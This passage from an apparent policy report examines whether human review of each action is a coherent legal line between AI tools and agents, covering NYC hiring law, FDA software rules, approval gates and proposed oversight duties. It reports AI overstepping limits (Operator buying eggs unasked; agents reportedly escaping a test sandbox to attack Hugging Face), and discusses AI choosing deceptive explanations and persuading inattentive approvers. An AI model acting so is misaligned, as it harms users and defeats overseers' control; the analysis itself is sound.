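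The new reasoning is better because it links urgency to the reviewer's lack of time. A clear explanation doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. But the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The 24-hour example suggests that the term covers much more than emergencies in which a doctor has only seconds to act.

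The exemption depends on whether a professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation. Developers don't have to show that doctors do so. A hospital could let its doctors approve the advice in batches, as Cigna's doctors did with claim refusals, and the software would still be exempt.

The exemption's effect is hard to measure because exempt products don't go through device review, so the FDA has no complete list of them. Researchers who want to study whether doctors catch bad advice from these products don't have one either.

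### Hiring: how much weight the score gets

New York City's rule comes closest of the four to testing actual human involvement, because it depends on how an employer uses the software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

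The words "substantially assist" could cover a lot of software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed them before enforcement began in July 2023. Under its rule, an employer is covered only if it does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the software's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions

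The New York Civil Liberties Union had warned about the proposed rules. NYCLU (2023) told the department that they would "stymie the law's mandate".

Suppose an employer judges applicants on a software score, an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If each counts for a third, the score no longer has more weight than any other criterion, so the employer needs no audit unless it also lets the score overrule the rest. But the score could still decide who gets the job if the interviewers rate nearly everyone 8 out of 10 and the work samples are all similar, because most of the difference between applicants would then come from the software.

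An applicant can't see these weights. Two employers using identical software can also have different duties, just as the same coding agent can be a tool for one customer and an agent for another.

### The study of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence that employers were following the law. In the autumn of 2023, the students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it mostly reflects professional jobs.

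It is tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, but the study couldn't establish that any particular one had. An employer with no published audit might:

- use no such software
- not know about the law
- have decided that its software falls outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but be keeping it private
- have posted it where the students didn't find it

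Some of these are violations and others are legal, but outsiders can't tell which are which. The researchers called this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covered.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right, but other employers clearly misunderstood the rule or were hedging. Some told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on such software, but that alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers employers that give the software's score the most weight. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software wasn't covered.

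Employers had reasons to keep quiet even if they knew the law applied. An audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The city's law permits a ratio of 0.7 but requires the employer to publish it, so a rejected applicant's lawyer can find it. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the published results probably look better than the full set would.

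Later evidence is consistent with this. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Employers can avoid the law by relying less on software, and the Cornell researchers acknowledged a benefit in this, since it gives employers a reason to let people make more of the decision. One employer told them that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. But an employer can get the same exemption by changing only how it describes its process. The researchers recommended covering any system that turns applicants' data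 into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

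The city mostly waited for complaints and received only two about these tools during the review period (Hoodline, 2026). Complaining was difficult, as 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) describes one call in which the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. To make a useful complaint, a candidate would also have to know that software had scored her and how heavily the employer had weighted the score.

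Even the Comptroller's figures leave out any employers that wrongly decided they were exempt and published nothing, and those employers matter most for the question of scope. According to Timko and Schmidt, all 32 companies had already published audits, so they had accepted that the law covered them, or at least acted as if they had. The 17 potential violations concern matters such as audit quality and auditor independence.

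The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to look for any. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and wider use of interviews and software demonstrations. Citing limited resources, it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Unless that changes, an employer that does not disclose its software has little reason to expect an inspection.

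New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and a city bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

### Who applies the label and who checks it

All four rules leave the first decision about supervision to the organisation that benefits from the result. They differ in how much discretion that organisation has and in what happens if it decides wrongly.

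| Field | What puts a system on the supervised side | What the other side triggers | Who decides first | Check on real supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | The design requires the driver to watch the road | Reports of more minor crashes | Manufacturer | Monitoring in some cars; federal investigations, often after crashes |
| Weapons | An operator selects the targets | Senior review, with exemptions | The Pentagon | Internal testing and training, with little public evidence |
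| Medical software | A professional can review the basis for the advice | Regulation as a medical device | Developer | No routine check on what professionals do |
| Hiring | The score gets no more weight than other factors and doesn't overrule them | Bias audit, publication and notice | Employer | Mostly complaints |

An inspector can apply the first three tests, at least roughly, by examining the product to see whether a car needs a driver to watch the road, whether a weapon can pick its own targets, or whether a program displays its reasons. For hiring software, the inspector would also have to examine the employer's process, because the same product can fall on either side of the line. A test based on design is easier to enforce, but it doesn't show whether a particular driver or doctor is paying attention. New York's test comes closer to measuring a person's real influence, but it has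 proved very hard to check.

The Pentagon and the FDA both recognise that people can't properly review some urgent decisions in the time available, but they respond in opposite ways. The FDA denies its exemption to software used for urgent decisions, while the Pentagon exempts some urgent defensive weapons from senior review. The Pentagon's choice is easier to defend for a gun that shoots down missiles than it would be for a system that targets people, because the gun's targets are objects and the crew could die waiting for an operator to act. Still, the Pentagon's exemption removes senior review where the operator can do the least.

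Misclassifying a system also matters much more in some fields than in others. If a carmaker wrongly classifies a Level 3 system as Level 2, NHTSA doesn't get reports of minor crashes but should still hear about every known death. If an employer in New York wrongly decides that its software doesn't substantially assist its decisions, it commissions no audit, publishes nothing and tells no candidates, so the people best placed to challenge the mistake never learn of it.

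## Is review of every action a coherent threshold?

Review of every action is a coherent threshold when a rule applies it to a particular installation, because an inspector can test whether every action there requires a person's approval before it runs. It is not coherent as a way to classify a product, since people can use the same product with or without review. Even for an installation, the threshold is a poor measure of risk, because it does not account for how much damage an action could do or how carefully the reviewer checked it.

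### The case for the line

The simplest argument for review is that a person can still stop an action that hasn't happened yet. The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases. A person who sees both plans in advance can reject the first, while a log of actions already taken would come too late to prevent the deaths.

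Approval also shows consent to a particular act. Without it, somebody has to work out what the user would have agreed to, as courts have long done for human agents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. Under US agency law, the assistant had authority to do this if it was reasonable to believe the boss had consented, and Desai and Riedl think it probably was. Consent can therefore cover acts that nobody approved individually, but the boss and the assistant may have to argue about what was reasonable, which they would not have to do if the boss had approved the $150.

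A record of approval also gives an employer, a bank or a court somebody to question. This is useful in a large organisation, where many people might have made the choice, but it isn't the only way to establish responsibility. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 without needing to find an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer.

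Finally, an inspector can test an approval gate by having the software request a test payment, withholding approval, and checking whether the money moves. Establishing that a model has good judgement is much harder. The gate blocks unapproved actions even when the approver is careless, but it can't ensure that the approver reviews an action before clicking.

### The tool-versus-agent debate since 2012

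The distinction between "tool AI" and "agent AI" comes from a debate about systems far more powerful than today's assistants. The Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the danger of machines vastly more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute was neglecting a safer kind of design.

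He described each kind of program as having two steps. Both kinds first calculate which action, A, would score highest on some measure, P, given a set of data, D. They differ in the second step:

- A *tool* summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well.
- An *agent* executes A.

Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought programmers could set most software to either tool or agent mode. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also display its top answers with their scores.

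A coding agent with permission prompts is not quite a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It acts as soon as the user clicks, whereas his tool never acts. Many prompts show a single command, without the alternatives and likely outcomes that his tool would show. An agent in a loop also collects new data with nearly every call instead of working from fixed data. Karnofsky did allow a tool a few simple, safe ways of collecting data, and it could propose others for a person to review. Programmers could remove the review of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. So even in this early defence of the distinction, people did not have to review every action forever.

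Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the summary would be harder to produce than it sounded. In one of his examples, the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, and the full reason is a search through billions of possible sequences, which no player could read. In another, a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check even that the protein would fold as predicted.

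If the program must give understandable explanations, it also needs a way to choose among them. If it chooses the one that leads to the best outcome by its own measure, it may choose a false explanation because it gets the user to do what scores well. Yudkowsky concluded that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" was "just more English", meaning that it described what someone wanted without providing a working design.

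He also denied that software naturally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without human approval, because getting human advice would be more trouble than it was worth. But he admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion".

His objection is strongest when the user can't judge the proposal, such as when someone who doesn't program approves a shell command. It is weaker for the traveller, who can check a date, an airport and a price without knowing how the assistant searched.

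### Why competition removes the reviewer

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen accepts that people could build tool AI but argues that they wouldn't stay with it. Gwern bases part of the argument on Amdahl's law. Under this law, if one part of a process takes a share *h* of the total time and can't go any faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

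Suppose an agent works for 50 minutes of a 60-minute coding job and the programmer spends the other 10 on approvals. Here *h* is 1/6, so a faster agent can never make the job more than six times as fast while approvals still take 10 minutes. If the agent becomes ten times faster, its part falls to 5 minutes and the job takes 15. Dropping the approvals would then save two thirds of the time, up from a sixth, even though the programmer reviews as quickly as before.

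Reviewers can also make results worse. In advanced chess, people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. But chess has a fixed goal, which the player and the program share. Rebooking a flight depends on what the traveller wants, so an assistant that is better than she is at finding flights may still need to ask her.

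Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only give advice. This assumes that the agent learns when not to act. The argument is also about performance, not safety, so it leaves out the risk that an agent allowed to fix a database could delete it.

Karnofsky considered the possibility that programmers would choose agents to get ahead of rivals. He thought anyone willing to release a powerful agent for that reason would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That remedy suits a reckless project better than ordinary commerce, in which millions of customers each save a few minutes by turning off approval prompts.

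For about a decade, the evidence was mixed. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum post from April 2023, judged both camps "fairly wrong" because AI systems had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". That judgement is now out of date. Gwern's economic prediction has held up well, at least for coding. Most users loosened the approval prompts when they could, and Anthropic then made automated review the default on several plans. Review of purchases has changed less, probably because a wrong purchase costs the customer money and a prompt takes only a few seconds.

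### Five demands on a threshold

A threshold that decides who has legal duties, or which software a website admits, should meet five demands. It should:

1. give a definite answer
2. keep giving the same answer unless something important changes
3. separate riskier systems from safer ones
4. resist attempts to get around it
5. let an outsider check the result

The human-review test can give a definite answer only if a rule specifies what an action is, whether reading data counts as one, and when review must happen. Taken literally, "every action" includes Yudkowsky's example of a computer reallocating memory, so practically all software would be an agent.

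A programmer uses Claude Code with prompts for every command and file change, then restarts it with the flag that turns off all the prompts. The model, files and task are the same, but if only consequential actions count, her tool has become an agent. Whether this is a defect depends on what the label is for. The change matters for predicting what might happen in the next hour, because a command that would have waited for her approval now runs immediately. But a label that depends on how a customer starts the program is useless for deciding whether Anthropic must have the product audited before selling it.

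A spam filter that moves messages to a junk folder without asking is an agent under the test. A program that prepares transfers of $200,000 and sends each one only after a clerk approves it is a tool. Suppose, hypothetically, that the filter wrongly hides one message in 1,000, at an average cost of $10, and that one in 1,000 proposed transfers would go to the wrong account and be impossible to recover. The tool could then cause much larger losses than the agent, so the label doesn't necessarily reflect the risk.

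| System | Label under the test | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, no review | Agent | $0.01 |
| Transfers, clerk catches 90% of errors | Tool | $20 |
| Transfers, clerk catches 10% of errors | Tool | $180 |
| Transfers, no review | Agent | $200 |

The test puts unreviewed transfers on the riskier side of the line and transfers reviewed by a clerk on the other side. It works best for comparing two versions of the same action and is almost no use for comparing different actions.

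The two clerks in the table use the same software and have the same label, but only one compares each account number with the invoice. The other approves without checking. The careless clerk's expected loss is nine times the attentive clerk's and close to the loss with no clerk at all, so in this example the loss depends far more on the clerk's attention than on whether approval is required.

If the flight assistant put all 30 calls in one script, and a script counted as one action, a single approval would be enough to classify it as a tool. A rule can prevent this by counting each effect, such as a payment, message or deletion, as a separate action, however the software produces it. One approval prompt could still cover several effects, but it would have to show each of them.

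Counting effects doesn't stop a company from steering the user towards approval. In another example from Desai and Riedl, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent picks one for $350 because the company behind it has a deal with the seller, although another seller has an identical model for $300. A prompt reading "Buy for $350?" would be accurate, and the user would probably approve it. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could gradually persuade a user who has stopped paying attention to approve riskier actions.

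An outsider can check an approval gate but not what the approver is thinking. Testing the gate is safer than relying on the company's description of it. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but it bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. He found out from a credit card notification.

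### Can software be the reviewer?

Claude Code's auto mode fails the human-review test because its reviewer is a classifier model, not a person. The American contract statutes support this reading, since both refer to review or action by an "individual", which in law normally means a human being. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the list of possible principals and agents in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law. The list separates "an individual" from organisations, governments and other entities that can have rights and obligations, and a classifier fits none of these categories.

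The statutes date from around 2000, so a supporter of automated review could fairly argue that their wording shouldn't settle what counts as good oversight. But review serves three purposes, and software can serve only one of them for the user.

Software may well be better than people at catching errors. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Kolt thinks human oversight alone is inadequate for AI agents, partly because relying on people to check systems designed to outperform them is circular and undermines the reason for delegating the work. He calls AI monitors promising but potentially perilous, because they have the same weaknesses as other AI agents and because people may trust the whole arrangement so much that a failure does widespread damage. He adds that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. This is true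 of a monitor that only writes reports, but a classifier that reviews a call before it runs can block it.

A classifier may usually be right about whether the traveller would agree to pay $450 for a flight, but its prediction isn't her consent. A man who correctly guesses that his neighbour would lend him her car still doesn't have her permission. The traveller herself can consent in advance by choosing auto mode and setting a price limit. Desai and Riedl make a related point about agency law, which requires both sides to agree to the relationship. Software can't agree, so they treat AI agents as tools in the everyday sense, even when the agents act without approval.

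**Carrying responsibility.** A human agent who breaks a duty may have to pay damages, lose her licence or go to prison, which gives her a reason to be careful. Kolt explains that this doesn't work for AI agents because, by default, they value neither money nor freedom. Developers could try to make an agent care about money, but an agent that wanted to protect its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user. So the user, her employer or the provider has to answer for what the classifier allows.

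A product can divide these jobs between software and the user. Software could check all 30 of the flight assistant's calls for errors, while the traveller approves only the payment and the cancellation, because those depend on her wishes. Her calendar would then change without her approval, so the assistant would be an agent under the test. It might still protect her better than an assistant that asks her to approve every call and has no other check.

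### Four repairs

**Reviewing only consequential actions** excludes memory allocation and most reads, so people can concentrate on a few decisions. But somebody must decide which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not be able to tell reliably. The same command can be harmless in a test copy and disastrous in a live database. Approving each consequential action separately also misses cases where several actions together break a limit.

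Desai and Riedl make the useful suggestion that the agent also explain its understanding of the task before it does anything irreversible. If an assistant says it chose the $150 courier because the job was urgent and had no price limit, the user can add a limit. They caution that an AI system's explanation may not match how it reached its decision, so a plausible one can create false confidence.

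Requiring effective review separates the two clerks, which counting clicks cannot do, but it also makes the label a matter of degree and much harder to check. An employer could plant errors among the real transfers and count how many a clerk catches, but a small test is weak evidence. A clerk who misses one error in four would still catch all 10 planted errors about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Her result could also be different a month later, when she is tired or has learned to trust the software.

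**The label could apply to the deployment instead of the product.** A deployment is a particular installation, with its own settings, tools and permissions. A bank that locks the approval prompts on has a tool, and a start-up that turns them off has an agent, even though both use the same software. This resolves the case of the programmer's flag if the label depends on the least supervised mode a user can reach, not the mode in use. However, somebody has to repeat the classification whenever the deployment changes, as with the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. Classifying deployments also doesn't help a legislature that wants to impose duties on a provider before the provider has any customers.

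**Levels could replace the line.** Approval can then lower a system's autonomy level without exempting it from the rules, so companies have less reason to add empty approval clicks. But a duty still has to start at some level, and if it starts at level 4, companies will argue about the boundary between levels 3 and 4. Levels also measure independence, not potential damage, so the spam filter would still rank above the bank transfers. In the framework from Feng and colleagues, the "user" can be another AI agent, so a system could have an "approver" at level 4 without any person consenting to its actions.

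No single repair meets all five demands:

| Version of the test | Definite answer | Stable | Tracks risk | Resists gaming | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, applied to a product | Only if "action" has a definition | No | Poorly | Poorly | The gate, but not attention |
| Consequential actions only | If the rule lists them | No | Better | Better, if effects count | The gate, but not attention |
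| Effective review | No; a matter of degree | No; varies with the reviewer | Better, for the same action | Better against empty clicks | With difficulty |
| Deployment | If "action" has a definition | Until the deployment changes | Poorly | Better, if settings are locked | The gate, but not attention |
| Levels | Unclear near the boundaries | Until the design changes | Partly | Partly | By testing the system |

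A rule could combine these repairs by listing the effects that need approval, applying to each deployment, and requiring software that blocks those effects until a person approves them. It would still work poorly if approvers were inattentive.

### Incoherent, vague or in the wrong place

Critics who call the test incoherent could mean several things. A definition is incoherent if it gives contradictory answers about the same case or sets a condition that nothing could meet. It is vague if some cases clearly fit and others clearly don't, but the cases in between have no settled answer, as with the word "tall". Vagueness is a much less serious fault, and the law works with many vague terms, including "reasonable".

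The threshold is incoherent if it gives a product a single label based on how people use it. If one customer approves every action and another approves none, the same product is both a tool and an agent. Classifying each deployment separately, instead of the product, removes the contradiction. A company is also being incoherent if it describes automated review as human review.

Review of every action is a coherent threshold if the test is read literally and applied to one deployment. A developer could build a system that holds every tool call until a person approves it, and an inspector could confirm that it does. Few people would want to use such a system, but the condition is clear and possible to meet. A better objection than incoherence is that the line is in the wrong place, because it puts the spam filter on the supposedly dangerous side and the $200,000 transfers on the supposedly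 safe side.

The tests based on "consequential" actions and "effective" review are vague. A list of effects settles whether most actions are consequential, though people will still disagree about some, such as reading a private message. "Effective" is harder to define precisely because attention varies by degree and leaves little evidence.

The difference between 30 approvals and one approval of a script has another cause, which is that the rule never defined an action. Two officials could read the same rule, count differently and both be right. Adding a sentence to the rule could correct this omission.

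The most defensible version would roughly be that, in a given deployment, no payment, outgoing message, deletion or release of private data can take effect until an identified person has approved it. That condition is coherent, fairly precise and testable. It ensures that a known person had the chance to stop each action, but not that this person understood the action or that it was safe.

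## What oversight duties should follow from each definition?

Each definition of an agent relies on a different feature, and the duties should follow that feature. If human review takes a system out of the definition, the company relying on the exemption should have to show that the review works. If the definition depends on what a system can do, the duties should apply whatever its approval settings. The definitions fall into four kinds:

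- human review: a system is an agent if it acts without a person's review, as in E-SIGN and UETA
- capability: a system is an agent if it is able to plan and act by itself, as in California's SB 1106
- delegated authority: a system is an agent if somebody has authorised it to act for them, which is close to Amazon's definition
- stakes: the word "agent" doesn't matter, and duties apply to uses that can seriously affect people, as in the EU's AI Act

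One system can fit all four, so a legislature can combine the duties.

### Evidence that review works

New York's hiring law shows the risk of letting employers decide for themselves whether a rule covers them when outsiders can't check. The deployer chooses the reviewers, sets their workload and holds the approval log, so it should have to prove that they do their job. California's SB 947 will put a similar burden on employers that use automated systems in dismissals.

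*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence a bank could provide. The lead author once headed the US agency that supervises national banks, but the paper is a working draft from September 2026 and is not binding. It grades each installation of an agent from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without anyone approving the action at the time.

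The human-review test separates grade T2 from grade T3. At T2, a person approves every material action after seeing exactly what it will affect. For example, an agent might check a loan applicant's credit and income and fill in the application, but pause for approval before each change to the bank's records. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or encounters a defined hazard.

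A bank can't classify an agent as T2 just by turning on approval prompts. The log has to show that reviewers take time over approvals, sometimes edit a proposal and sometimes reject one. If they consistently approve by reflex, the agent is classified as T3. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting harmless errors among the real proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it isn't enough alone |
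|---|---|---|
| Approval times | Very short times suggest that nobody read the proposal | A long time may mean the reviewer was away |
| Edit rate | The reviewer engages with the details | A good agent needs few edits |
| Rejection rate | The reviewer is willing to refuse | An employer can set a quota |
| Planted errors caught | The reviewer notices mistakes | It covers only the kinds of mistake planted |

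Planted errors are the hardest of these to fake, but a convincing test needs a fair number of them. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047), so catching 29 in a row is good evidence that her true rate is above 90%. The programmer with 200 prompts a day needed a rate of about 98% to let through only one dangerous command a year. Showing that she exceeds that rate would require catching 149 planted errors in a row.

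That is about one planted error in every 300 prompts, since she answers 46,000 in a working year. The software would have to block each planted action even if she approved it. Frequent tests might also keep her alert, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones.

Someone other than the deployer also needs to check the evidence. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between a bank that only describes its agent, one that runs its own tests, and one that has a qualified outsider run them. An exemption based on description alone would repeat New York's mistake. For a high-stakes system, outside testing seems worth the cost.

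These methods don't work well for the traveller. She answers only 4 prompts per trip, too few to measure how well she reviews them, and nobody will plant errors in her bookings to test her. The provider would have to test its prompts on a sample of users instead, as Yan did. That would show how well typical users review, but not whether this traveller read the fare before she approved it.

### Logs, limits and a stop, whatever the approval setting

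Duties based on what a system can do suit products whose users can change the approval settings at any time. Even when approval prompts are on, the provider of an assistant that can spend money should build in a log, limits on access and a way to stop the assistant, because the user may turn the prompts off a minute later.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose deciding how strict oversight duties should be by scoring a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, authority to act, access to other systems and reversibility. A single 3 puts the system in the high-risk tier, so a good score for supervision can't offset a 3 on another dimension.

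The flight assistant is high-risk even if the traveller approves all 30 calls. Those approvals give it the lowest score for autonomy, but it still scores 3 for carrying out transactions and 3 for reaching third-party systems. Low-risk systems need measures such as documentation and audit logs, medium-risk ones need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk ones need more rigorous controls, such as third-party validation.

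This rule is too blunt to put into law as it stands. Long-term memory also scores 3, so an assistant that remembers a student's vocabulary lists from week to week would be in the same tier as one that moves money. Ignoring the approval setting is easier to justify than letting any one of twelve features decide the tier.

Hsu and colleagues instead sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. A calendar entry is reversible, an email to a hotel is hard to reverse, and a payment is irreversible. Based on actions alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that can only read less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that sensitive data can make reading much riskier.

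Limits on access have to exist in the software as well as in a policy. A bank may write that an agent has read-only access even though the agent's login also allows changes. Hsu and colleagues would record that conflict and test what the agent can actually do. They would treat the test results as out of date after a significant change, such as a new model or tool.

A case from July 2026 shows why testing the limits matters. OpenAI was testing models in a supposedly isolated environment when, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, its agents escaped and broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents carried out the attack. No person could have reviewed each action of 700 agents, so the environment had to contain them.

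The provider also needs to consider what happens when a stop button interrupts a task partway through. If the traveller presses it after the assistant has cancelled her old booking but before it has bought the new ticket, she has no flight. A better design would secure the new seat before cancelling anything, or at least tell her which steps are complete. The provider can test this by interrupting the assistant at each stage and checking what has been booked or cancelled.

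Most of these duties are still proposals or advice. Baker McKenzie reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends human oversight, logging, clear accountability and giving an agent only the access it needs. Even when everyone follows the capability duties, an assistant can stay within its limits, log every step and still buy a ticket that the traveller didn't want.

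### Duties of the party that delegates

Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that the law should focus less on whether a person is nominally in the loop and more on who gave the system its authority. Once an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review, that choice should create legal duties. The organisation should set the agent's authority in advance, and if several companies are involved, they should agree who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong.

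On this view, the recruiter's approval of every rejection email wouldn't excuse her employer, because it also chose to let software do the ranking.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, applies a version of this idea to consumers. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It would give users a right to have an agent act for them on large online platforms and, in return, would put duties on the agent. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of the draft, lists travel booking among the intended uses.

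The U.S. Senate discussion draft of 29 June sets out the duties in detail. An agent covered by the bill would have to:

- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- avoid benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- keep records of its actions in real time and show them to the user on request
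- use her data only as needed for the service, and never for advertising
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with her express and specific permission, which she can withdraw

The provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when calculating a fine.

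Nobody could waive these duties by contract or by "any form of user consent", including approval of a permission prompt. Suppose the flight assistant recommends a $450 ticket because the airline pays its provider a commission, although an equally good flight costs $380. Under the human-review test, the traveller's approval makes the assistant a tool. Under the draft, the provider would still breach its duty of loyalty, because her approval can't waive it. Her approval would remain relevant to other questions, such as whether the purchase followed her directions.

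However, the draft's definition covers only an agent that a user has authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", so an assistant with unlimited, undocumented access would arguably fall outside it and owe none of the duties. Such an assistant would also have no right of access to the platforms, but it might not need one. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with a platform as if it were the user, which is roughly how Perplexity's Comet works.

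The bill also may not cover every service involved in booking a flight. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The traveller's email service may meet that threshold, but the airline that takes her payment may not.

The bill's largest omission is that it doesn't settle who bears the loss from an unwanted purchase, or when an agent's act legally binds the user. In Davis Wright Tremaine's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider. If the flight assistant buys a ticket for the wrong date, UETA probably binds the traveller to the purchase. The provider might have breached its duty of care, but the bill doesn't determine who bears the $450 loss.

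The bill also depends on technical standards for proving that a user has authorised an agent and for withdrawing that permission. Some of the prerequisites did not yet exist when Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* examined the June draft. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

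### The defence that AB 316 removes

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* already bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section comes from AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

The rule applies to tools and agents alike. If the flight assistant wrongly cancels the traveller's return flight, its provider can't escape liability by arguing that the assistant decided to do so by itself. The traveller can't use that argument either if the assistant sends the hotel a damaging false accusation about an employee, who then sues her.

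Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. Permission prompts can also support this last argument. If the traveller approved the cancellation, the provider could present her click as evidence that the loss was partly her fault.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, warns of this outcome. It argues that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the authority or resources to supervise them, so users risk becoming "liability sponges" that absorb the blame. It names four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, being able to control it and intervening in time. A court that applied these to the cancellation could ask whether the prompt mentioned the return flight. If it didn't, her click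 is weak evidence that she was at fault.

AB 316 doesn't require companies to keep logs, provide a way to stop the AI, or test reviewers. But it makes those measures more attractive, because a company that can't blame the AI needs other evidence that it acted reasonably.

### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties depend mainly on what a system is for. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Nannini and colleagues write that the rules for an agent depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's actions, connections and data flows, and the people it affects.

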